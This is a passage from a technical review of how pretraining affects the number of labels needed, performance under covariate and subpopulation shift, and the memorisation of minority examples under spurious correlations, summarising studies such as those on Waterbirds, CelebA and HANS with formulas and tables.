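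The two-stage bounds also differ from what happens in practice. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) observe in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* that larger pretraining runs reduce the number of target labels needed. In bounds like that of Du and colleagues, however, more source data shrinks only the representation term and leaves the term for the target labels unchanged.

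They propose a different analysis, in which the developer inserts a small trainable function, called an adapter, between the pretrained feature extractor and the pretrained final layers. To go from photographs of beds to clip art of beds, for example, the adapter might only need to rotate and shift the features. Better pretraining provably reduces the number of target labels needed if it leaves the adapter a simpler correction to learn. In their experiments, larger pretrained models did work with shallower adapters.

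### The cost of a shift

So far, the target labels have come from the distribution on which the model is tested. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the exact excess error of least squares in this case, for normally distributed inputs:

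$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{test}}\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1})}{n-d-1} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\text{test variance in direction } i}{\text{training variance in direction } i}$$

$\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ are the covariance matrices of the training and test inputs, and the directions are those along which the training inputs vary independently. Without a shift, each ratio is 1, so the sum is $d$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

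If a direction has variance 0.01 in training and 1 in testing, its weight is estimated imprecisely, because the training inputs barely vary along it and noise hides its effect. The variance is 100 times larger in testing, so this direction adds as much expected test error as 100 directions with equal variance in training and testing. The scarce minority examples in Waterbirds create a similar problem, because bird and background rarely vary separately in training but often do in a balanced test set.

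The next table applies the approximate formula to the running example.

| Features | Sum of variance ratios | Labels for an excess error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 raw dimensions, no shift | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 raw dimensions, one with ratio 100 | 2,099 | 20,990 |
| 20 pretrained dimensions, no shift | 20 | 200 |
| 20 pretrained dimensions, one with ratio 100 | 119 | 1,190 |
| 20 pretrained dimensions, one absent from training | infinite | no number is enough |

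Pretraining still greatly reduces the number of labels needed under the shift, but the poorly covered direction now accounts for most of those that remain. That direction added only 5% to the number of labels with 2,000 raw dimensions, but it multiplies the number by six with 20. Once pretraining has reduced the labels needed for the ordinary directions, the remaining problem is mainly coverage. A shift can also make the task easier if the test inputs vary mostly along directions that the training data cover well.

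If the training inputs have no variance in a direction, no amount of training data can determine the weight for that direction. This limit applies to specialised methods as well as ERM, so they also need another source for the missing information. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) notes that, without some assumption linking the training and test distributions, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true weights under covariate shift as the data grow.

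Pretraining can sometimes increase the overlap between training and test data by changing the features. If a network gives a photograph and a sketch of the same dog similar features, a classifier trained on the photographs has already learned most of what it needs to classify the sketches. If the network gives them very different features, the overlap can be as poor as it was with raw pixels.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, found that for a large class of linear problems, on the order of $N^2$ source examples are as effective as $N$ examples from the target (test) distribution. Ignoring constants, 200 target labels are as useful as 40,000 source labels. Fine-tuning on even a small number of target examples can also drastically reduce the source data needed.

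### Measured savings

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) is an early attempt to measure the saving in neural networks. The OpenAI team trained language models to predict Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on ordinary text. They then asked how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning, the answer was about 1,000 times as much as the fine-tuning data. When data were scarce, the results followed a power law:

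$$D_T = A\,D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

$D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ the number of parameters, $D_T$ the amount of Python data that pretraining replaces, and $A$ a constant. The ratio $D_T/D_F$ falls by a factor of about 6.6 for every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. With very large datasets, the smallest pretrained models did worse than those trained from scratch, as if pretraining had given them a starting point they could not recover from. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, and did not rule out that better tuning would fix it. They measured transfer only to Python, and they measured data in characters, not labels.

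More recent studies measure label savings directly, and most of the savings are smaller. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compared three pretrained models for heart recordings with a strong supervised network. The pretrained models matched the network's performance at 250 to 1,000 labelled recordings using 11% to 62% as many, or 1.6 to 9 times fewer. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) found in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* that two pretrained models needed significantly fewer labelled chest X-rays than a ResNet-50 baseline. They could also forecast where performance would level off using learning curves from just 50 labelled cases, which could help a hospital decide when to stop labelling.

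*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) reports a company's results on payment data. On two merchants' data, the pretrained model did better with 25% of the labels than the same architecture trained from scratch with all of them. The gain was larger for a business with only 732 positive training examples. Average precision was very low for both models, but the pretrained one reached 0.82% with 10% of the labels, while the one trained from scratch reached 0.11% with all of them.

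These savings are mostly well below the factor of 100 in the linear example. One likely reason is that a network trained from scratch doesn't need labels in proportion to its raw input dimensions, because its architecture and regularisation already rule out many functions. Another is that no real pretrained representation contains exactly the features a task needs. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) argues that the number of labels needed should scale with the dimension of the representation, not the input. Its encoder, pretrained on survey data from 43 countries, ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 74% to 79% of the time after training on 50 examples from a new country. This result is consistent with the argument, but testing the argument would require experiments that vary the dimension.

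*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for distribution shift. The researchers pretrained a network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing around one family of wing sections. They then fine-tuned it on a second family, either with the same physical model or with an added model of how smooth flow becomes turbulent. In each case, they also trained an identical network from scratch and calculated how many times more simulations it needed to predict lift equally well.

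| Simulations for fine-tuning | Saving with new shapes | Saving with new shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 times | 2.58 times |
| 5,000 | 1.56 times | 1.86 times |
| 10,000 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

The saving shrank as data accumulated, as it did for Python. Pretraining helped less under the larger shift when there were 1,000 simulations, but it helped more under the larger shift when there were at least 5,000, perhaps because the network trained from scratch still had more left to learn. The effect of a larger shift on the benefit of pretraining therefore depends on the amount of data.

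Spreading a budget of 1,000 simulations over many wing sections, instead of simulating fewer sections under many conditions, lowered the error both for new shapes alone and for new shapes with changed physics. It also raised the saving from 3.3 to 4.0 times for new shapes alone, but produced no clear increase when the physics changed as well. This fits the covariance formula, since training on more shapes adds variation in the directions along which the test shapes differ. The pretraining data already covered the flight conditions but contained nothing about the new physics.

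Most of the benefit came from the pretrained features. When Pochinapeddi and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a small adapter beside it, they kept 83% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave over training from scratch. The same adapter beside a frozen random network did worse than training from scratch.

Without any target labels (zero-shot), however, the pretrained network did barely better than predicting no lift at all. Its average error in predicting lift was 88% of the average lift for new shapes and 94% when the physics changed too. Pretraining reduced the number of target labels the network needed, but it still needed some. This limits what we can conclude from these measurements about domain generalisation, where the developer has no labels from the test domain.

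### Does this explain ERM's strength?

Lower sample complexity can explain why ERM and specialised methods often tie, because when only a few weights are left to estimate, ERM can estimate them well from the available labels. The specialised methods started from the same pretrained network in DomainBed and should have benefited as well, so lower sample complexity does not give ERM an advantage over them.

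A theoretical result gives ERM a stronger claim. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied maximum likelihood estimation, which is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as its loss. The usual loss for training classifiers is of this kind. Under covariate shift, and given enough data, its excess error on the test distribution is at most proportional to

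$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions, which measure how much each distribution reveals about the model's parameters. For linear regression with centred inputs and unit noise, they are just the two covariance matrices, so this is the same trace as before. Ge and colleagues then prove that no algorithm using the same training data can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. A shift can make the problem much harder, but in this setting a specialised algorithm cannot make it much easier.

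The theorem requires the model to be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between input and label. If a developer fits a straight line to a curve, the best line for the training inputs may be a poor one for the test inputs, and more training data will not change that. Ge and colleagues prove that in some such cases, ERM converges to the wrong predictor while importance weighting converges to the right one. Importance weighting counts a training example more heavily if its input is more common in the test distribution, so the developer must know or estimate that distribution.

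Ge and colleagues consider large networks flexible enough to be approximately well specified, but a linear layer on a frozen pretrained representation may not be. It needs few labels because it can express few functions, and the right one may not be among them. Full fine-tuning relaxes this restriction but loses some of the saving in labels. The theorem also holds only up to a constant factor, so it cannot predict gaps as small as those between methods in DomainBed, which are mostly around a percentage point.

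The theorem also does not apply when the relation between input and label changes, as in Colored MNIST. More labels would not correct ERM's reliance on colour there, because that reliance is not an estimation error. Reducing the number of labels needed would only let ERM learn the colour rule with less data.

Specialised methods can also need fewer labelled examples than ERM when their assumptions hold. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) compares standard linear regression on target data with a method that uses relations that hold across all the domains. Standard regression needs about $d/\epsilon$ target labels for an excess error of $\epsilon$, so an error ten times smaller takes ten times as many labels. When the invariant relations are favourable, the number of labels the second method needs grows slightly faster than $d$ but does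 not depend on $\epsilon$. Pretraining lowers $d$ for both methods, but it does not give ERM information about which relations are invariant.

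## When does standard training memorise exceptions, and does pretraining prevent it?

Standard training (ERM) tends to memorise exceptions when a spurious feature explains most of the training data and the remaining examples have enough distinctive details for the model to fit them one by one. Pretraining supplies better core features, which makes memorisation less likely but does not prevent it. Image networks pretrained on ImageNet still memorise minority examples in Waterbirds. Pretrained language models can learn from a few hundred exceptions among hundreds of thousands of examples, but they do no better than models trained from scratch when the exceptions are too scarce.

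### The role of noise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, explain the mechanism with a linear classifier and two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has three parts:

- a core feature that matches the label
- a spurious feature that agrees with the label for 90% of training examples but only half of test examples, and that is five times as large as the core feature
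- noise, a long list of random numbers unique to each example

In Waterbirds, these would correspond to the bird, the background and incidental details such as the exact pattern of ripples. Because the spurious feature is larger, a small weight on it has a large effect, and gradient descent learns it first. The classifier then gets the 90% majority right and the minority wrong.

Without the noise, ERM can correct the remaining errors only by raising the weight on the core feature until it outweighs the spurious one. The classifier then also gets new minority examples right. With the noise, ERM can correct each minority example by putting weight on that example's own random numbers. The training loss falls to zero, and no error remains that would raise the weight on the core feature. (Data augmentation can work against this, since it changes some of an image's incidental details every time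 the network sees it.)

To illustrate the difference, suppose there are 90 majority and 10 minority examples, the core feature is +1 or −1, and the spurious feature is +5 or −5. With almost no regularisation, logistic regression approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. The right-hand column assumes that the examples' noise vectors are perpendicular to each other and each have a squared length of 100.

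| Contribution to the score for the correct label | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Spurious feature, majority example | 0 | 0.56 |
| Spurious feature, minority example | 0 | −0.56 |
| Own noise, minority example in training | none | 1.28 |
| **Total for a new majority example** | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **Total for a new minority example** | 1.00 | −0.28 |

A minority example in the training set scores −0.28 + 1.28 = 1, where the 1.28 comes from its memorised noise, so the classifier gets it right. The noise in a new minority example matches nothing the classifier has memorised, so the score stays at about −0.28 and the prediction is wrong. If the squared length of the noise were below about 47, memorising an example would take such large weights that ERM would rely mainly on the core feature.

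Bayat and colleagues prove a general version of this result for large datasets with weak regularisation. ERM classifies every training example correctly whether or not the noise vanishes. If the noise vanishes, the probability that ERM classifies a new example correctly approaches 1. If the noise remains, ERM's prediction for a new example almost always follows the spurious feature, so its accuracy would be about 50% on the balanced test set and close to 0% on the minority groups.

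The result with noise has two further conditions. The noise must have many more dimensions than $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so that different examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The scale $\gamma$ of the spurious feature must be much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each of its $d$ dimensions and $m$ is the number of majority examples. This scale ensures that the classifier learns the spurious feature first.

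The proof depends on the score that a minority training example gets for its correct label, which is approximately

$$w_{\text{core}} - \gamma\, w_{\text{spurious}} + \sigma^2 d\,\alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how strongly example $i$ contributes to the learned weights. ERM has to make this sum positive. Without noise, the last term is zero, so the core feature has to outweigh the spurious one. With noise, the last term can make the sum positive even when the spurious feature outweighs the core one.

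Real networks can fall between the two cases, as the ResNet-50 with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds did.

### Larger models and the number of examples to memorise

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) tested whether larger models memorise more. It trained models of different sizes with a reweighted objective, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. The 56 waterbirds on land then count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

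On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the spurious feature because very few of the blond people in the training set are men. The researchers varied the width of a small ResNet. On Waterbirds, they passed each image through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, turned its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those features.

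| | Model with the lowest worst-group test error | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1, the smallest | 12.4% | 25.6% | rises to over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so a developer looking only at averages would choose the largest model. The Waterbirds result also shows that pretrained features alone do not prevent memorisation. The random features add ways to fit individual images, but they add no information about birds beyond what the frozen network had already extracted.

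Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of examples a model has to memorise. A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example, in any group, for which that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. Memorising examples requires larger weights, and training favours small weights, so a large model tends to rely on whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise.

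In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background misclassifies 240 of the 4,795 training images, leaving 240 exceptions to memorise. If a rule based on the bird misclassified 10% of the images, it would leave about 480 exceptions, so the background rule would need less memorisation. If better features reduced that error to 2%, the bird rule would leave 96. Pretraining could therefore reduce memorisation by making the core feature, the bird, less noisy. It could also have the opposite effect if the pretrained network recognises backgrounds more reliably than birds.

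Sagawa and colleagues studied a linear model, assuming that at most one in 2,001 training examples is from the minority and that the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one. They proved that when the classifier has enough noise dimensions to memorise examples, its worst-group error is at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. On similar data, a reweighted classifier with no noise dimensions can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

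Simulations on 3,000 examples confirmed that majority share and feature noise affect whether larger models do worse on the worst group. With a 90% majority and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Larger models did better on the worst group when the majority and minority groups were the same size or the spurious feature was noisy enough.

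If this explanation is right, deleting majority examples while keeping the whole minority should help, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer majority examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues deleted majority examples at random until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA, and trained with plain ERM on the rest. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best reweighted model on the full data. Average error was about 11% for both. The method needs group labels, and it discards most of the data.

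Reweighting cannot have the same effect in a large model. Once a linear model can fit every example, reweighted training leads to the same classifier as ordinary ERM, whatever the weights.

### Why larger pretrained models can do better

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks of several sizes with ERM until the networks fitted the training data. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Larger versions of the language model BERT also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. On CelebA, size made no clear difference.

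The two studies differ in their objective, in which weights they trained and in how the networks started.

| Study | Objective | What was trained | Starting weights | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | reweighted | whole network | no pretraining reported | much worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | reweighted | classifier on random features | pretrained and frozen | worse |
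| Sagawa and colleagues, both datasets | ERM | as above | as above | poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | whole network | pretrained | better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, little change on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | whole network | random | little change |

The training objective explains much of the conflict. Reweighting makes a small model fit the minority examples, so it learns the core feature, and its accuracy on the minority can then fall as model size increases. Small ERM models already perform poorly on the minority. Sagawa and colleagues found worst-group errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds for ERM models of all sizes. Pham and colleagues repeated that set-up with ERM and also found that error did not rise with size.

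The improvement in larger pretrained networks, which the objective does not explain, probably came from better pretrained features. The two Waterbirds experiments enlarged the network in different ways. Adding random features to a frozen network adds only capacity, whereas replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 also brings better pretrained features. The flat results for networks trained from scratch fit this explanation, though neither study varied capacity and feature quality separately.

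Even so, the improvement started from a low worst-group accuracy. Pham and colleagues list 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, against 84.6% for GroupDRO in earlier work. The corresponding figures were 58.4% and 88.3% on CelebA, and 67.5% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. They recommend GroupDRO when group labels are available and larger pretrained models when they are not.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of using a larger model also depends on how a developer balances the classes, which requires only the ordinary class labels. They fine-tuned image networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and five sizes of BERT. With suitable balancing, larger models gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy, even among those that fitted all the training data. Size made no difference or did harm when the balancing was unsuitable or absent.

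Some ways of balancing classes can cause memorisation. One common method samples the rarer class more often, and another gives it more weight in the loss. On CelebA and a dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy fell during training with both methods until it was no better than with unbalanced training. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the smallest group, such as blond men, because the same few examples appeared repeatedly.

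Deleting examples from the larger class avoids this repetition and worked best on CelebA. On Waterbirds it did harm, because it also removed about two-thirds of the 184 landbirds on water. Deleting some of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often reached 81.1% on Waterbirds. All of these networks were pretrained, so pretraining did not stop them from memorising examples they saw too often.

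### Learning from a few counterexamples

The clearest evidence that pretraining helps a model generalise from exceptions comes from language. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues used two tasks in which shared words are a spurious feature (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020).

In the first task, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In the MNLI training set (also called MultiNLI), when two sentences share most of their words, one usually implies the other. The HANS test set includes many pairs that break this pattern. For example, "the lawyer near the judge smiled" does not imply "the judge smiled". In the second task, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The model is trained on QQP and tested on PAWS, which contains pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings.

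| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base size | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large size | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large size | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the model without pretraining performed at chance, and both larger models and more pretraining text helped. RoBERTa, for example, has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. On PAWS, pretraining made almost no difference.

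Tu and colleagues show that pretrained models depend on exceptions in the task data to do well on HANS, and not on having learned in pretraining that shared words are a poor guide to meaning. In 727 of the 393,000 MNLI training pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first but is not implied by it. When the researchers removed such counterexamples, starting with the pairs that shared the most words, most pretrained models fell close to chance on HANS by the time 6.4% of the training data was gone, no better than models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

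QQP also contains 247 counterexamples, but these were too few for the pretrained models to use, apparently because PAWS is harder than HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from each test set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, which is built from a few templates, but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. The number of exceptions a pretrained model needs therefore depends on how complicated the exceptions are.

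Longer training also improved accuracy on the counterexamples, which kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after three to five. Training the base-size BERT for longer raised its HANS accuracy to 62.5%, from the 53.8% reported in an earlier study. LaBonte and colleagues saw the reverse on CelebA, where longer training with repeated minority examples lowered worst-group accuracy. Fitting the exceptions helps only if the model fits them with a pattern they share, rather than fitting each one separately.

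### Does pretraining delay memorisation?

Wrong labels allow a more direct test, because a model can fit a random label only by memorising it. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text after scrambling up to half of the labels. BERT first learned the general patterns, then stopped improving for several passes through the data, and only then began to memorise the wrong labels.

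During the middle phase, BERT fit almost none of the wrong labels. With 30% of the labels scrambled, its validation score was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The same network without pretraining scored lower overall and had no such phase. Pretraining delayed memorisation but did not prevent it, since BERT eventually fit the wrong labels.

This delay may not extend to images. Tänzer and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, and it began to memorise them immediately. The two experiments differ in architecture, task and type of pretraining, so we cannot tell which of these matters.

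A model that resists memorising exceptions can also fail to learn from rare examples that are correctly labelled. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the examples of one kind of name, BERT needed about 25 sentences containing it before it predicted that kind at all, and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 before it made any such predictions. Ignoring rare examples is useful if their labels are wrong, but the minority examples in Waterbirds and MNLI are correctly labelled.

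Memorising can be harmless. In a regression example, Bayat and colleagues show that a model can learn the true relation first, then use each example's noise only to fit small errors in that example's label, and still predict well on new inputs. Memorising does harm when the noise is strong enough for the model to fit the data with it before learning the true relation.

Theory suggests that the effect of pretraining also depends on how fine-tuning begins. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive exact errors for a simplified linear network. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them. Other starting points suit other tasks. The analysis does not cover spurious features, but it gives one reason why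 two networks pretrained on the same data might differ in how much they reuse their pretrained features.

### Finding memorised examples in trained networks

Several studies have looked for memorisation of minority examples inside trained networks. Bayat and colleagues measured self-influence, which is the change in a network's confidence in an example's label when that example is left out of training:

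$$\hat p_{\text{trained with } i}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat p_{\text{trained without } i}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

High self-influence means that the network fits an example only because it was trained on that example. Self-influence was approximated, because retraining the network thousands of times would take too much compute. On Waterbirds, minority examples had higher self-influence than majority examples under ERM, even though the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet.

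You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, investigated which parts of the network are responsible for memorisation. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off the one to three channels (which they call neurons) with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups but by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, as expected if these channels served mainly to memorise training images.

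However, a change of 11.96 points corresponds to only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The network also initially classified only 47.8% of those training images correctly, so it had not memorised most of them. Minority examples may simply lie closer to the class boundary, where any disturbance changes more predictions.

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it tests the effect on new examples. For each of 100 minority and 100 other images in CelebA, they removed channels one at a time until the network's prediction flipped, choosing channels that had little effect on other images. Minority images generally needed fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels tied to a minority image raised test accuracy on the worst group, blond men, so those channels had been interfering with predictions for new images of blond men.

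They then built a network that keeps memorisation in separate neurons. In one layer, 20% of the neurons are active for every training image. Each image also activates its own fixed, random selection of the remaining neurons, which the network can use to memorise it. At test time, only the shared neurons stay active. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about 80% with the memorising neurons off and about 45% with them on, so the trained network could do much better on the minority than its ordinary predictions suggested. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data relies on a similar observation that ERM often learns core features but gives them too little weight.

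Signs of memorisation can also help identify minority examples when the groups are unlabelled. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for these signs in a fully trained network, on the grounds that a fit tailored to one example is easier to disturb. Rebalancing the training data with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

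Some minority examples may be hard to detect in this way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses how quickly a model's score for each example's correct label grows during training. In its simplified setting, this growth always slows for majority examples, and it speeds up for a minority example only if its spurious features are strong relative to its core features. Growth also slows for a minority example with clear core features, though less than for a comparable majority example, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

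### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues also used their analysis to design a specialised method, memorisation-aware training (MAT). Memorisation cannot be detected from a network's predictions on the examples it has memorised, but a network that was not trained on those examples will often get them wrong. MAT therefore trains two auxiliary networks on different halves of the data and uses each one's predictions on the other half.

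The main network then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ contains the network's scores for each class and $\bar p$ is the calibrated prediction of the auxiliary network. For a landbird on land, the auxiliary network is usually right, so the loss is already low and the main network has little to learn from that image. For a waterbird on land, it is usually wrong, and the main network has to produce a much higher score for the correct class to make up for this. Unlike reweighting, the added term changes the classifier that training eventually reaches.

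The next table compares worst-group accuracy for pretrained networks. GroupDRO used group labels from both the training and validation data, while ERM and MAT used only the validation labels, to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | MAT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
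| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 69.5 | 74.0 | 73.8 |

ERM trailed MAT by between 4.5 and 43 points, even though all three methods started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 or BERT. The gap was much larger on the image datasets than on the text datasets. Without any group labels, MAT kept most of its lead on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but on CivilComments it led by less than a point, 68.1% to 67.2%. Each of these datasets has a known spurious feature and a small group that contradicts it, unlike most of DomainBed's datasets, where ERM holds up well.

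## Which distribution shifts does pretraining help with?

Pretraining helps most when a shift brings new kinds of input, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs. It helps much less when the test inputs are familiar but the training data are biased, as in Waterbirds. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposed this rule of thumb after studying a linear model and testing the idea on variants of ImageNet. Later results mostly fit the rule, but the boundary between the two cases is gradual, and badly chosen fine-tuning can destroy the benefit on new kinds of input.

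### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses these proportions. Outdoor cats are rare in training but do appear, so the shift is in-support. A model can still fail if it uses the setting to predict the animal.

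A shift is out-of-support if some test inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. For example, if every training photograph shows an animal by day and the test photographs show animals at night, the model has to extrapolate.

Subpopulation shifts like the one in Waterbirds are usually in-support, while domain generalisation nearly always involves an out-of-support shift. Most of DomainBed's datasets therefore have out-of-support shifts. Colored MNIST is an exception because both colours appear with both labels in training.

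### What the initial weights can change

The theoretical argument concerns a linear classifier with weights $w$ in $d$ dimensions and labels $y$ of +1 or −1. Gradient descent starts from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which are either random or the result of pretraining, and minimises the logistic loss

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

The theorem has two conditions. The training inputs must all lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions, which means that some features or combinations of features never vary in training. The loss must also have a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

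$$\hat w = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^*$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. Pretraining affects the result only through this term, so it can change predictions only for inputs that have a component perpendicular to $W$.

Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so no training step can change the part of the weights perpendicular to $W$. Inside $W$, the loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

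For example, suppose the training set contains the input (1, 0) four times, labelled positive three times and negative once. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label is 75%, which requires a first weight of ln 3, or about 1.10. The second weight never changes, because the second feature is always zero.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Probability of a positive label for (1, 0) | Probability of a positive label for (1, −1) |
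|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| (0.5, 2), "pretrained" | (1.10, 2) | 75% | 29% |

The two models agree on (1, 0), however often it appears in the test set. They disagree on (1, −1), which the first classifies as positive and the second as negative. The second is right only if the pretrained weight of 2 suits the new task, so under the theorem, pretraining can hurt as well as help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case of a harmful starting point. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, was still sensitive to them after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class.

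The theorem also shows why a perfect spurious correlation differs from a merely strong one. Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training, so the only input is (1, 1), again with three positive labels and one negative. The data determine the sum of the two weights, 1.10, but not their difference. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.55, 0.55) and give an exception such as (1, −1) a score of 0, which is no better than chance. Pretrained weights of (2, 0), which favour the core feature, end at (1.55, −0.45) and give the same exception a score of 2. If the training set also contained such exceptions, some with each label so that the loss still had a minimum, the data would determine both weights and the starting point would not matter.

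### Four artificial shifts

To test whether deep networks behave the same way, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four modified versions of ImageNet. In two of them, they tinted images by mixing each pixel with a colour at 25% strength.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | random colour | in-support |
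| Label shift | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | shares reversed | in-support |
| Unseen tint | no tint | random colour | out-of-support |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

They trained a vision transformer from scratch as a baseline and tested it at different points in training. They then fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of similar size, CLIP and AugReg, and measured their effective robustness, which is how far their accuracy under shift exceeds the baseline's trend. Effective robustness was close to zero for both in-support shifts and substantial for both out-of-support shifts.

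The two tint shifts make a good comparison because their test images have the same random tints and only their training images differ. Pretraining helped when the fine-tuning images had no tint, but not when the networks had learned to use the tint to predict the class.

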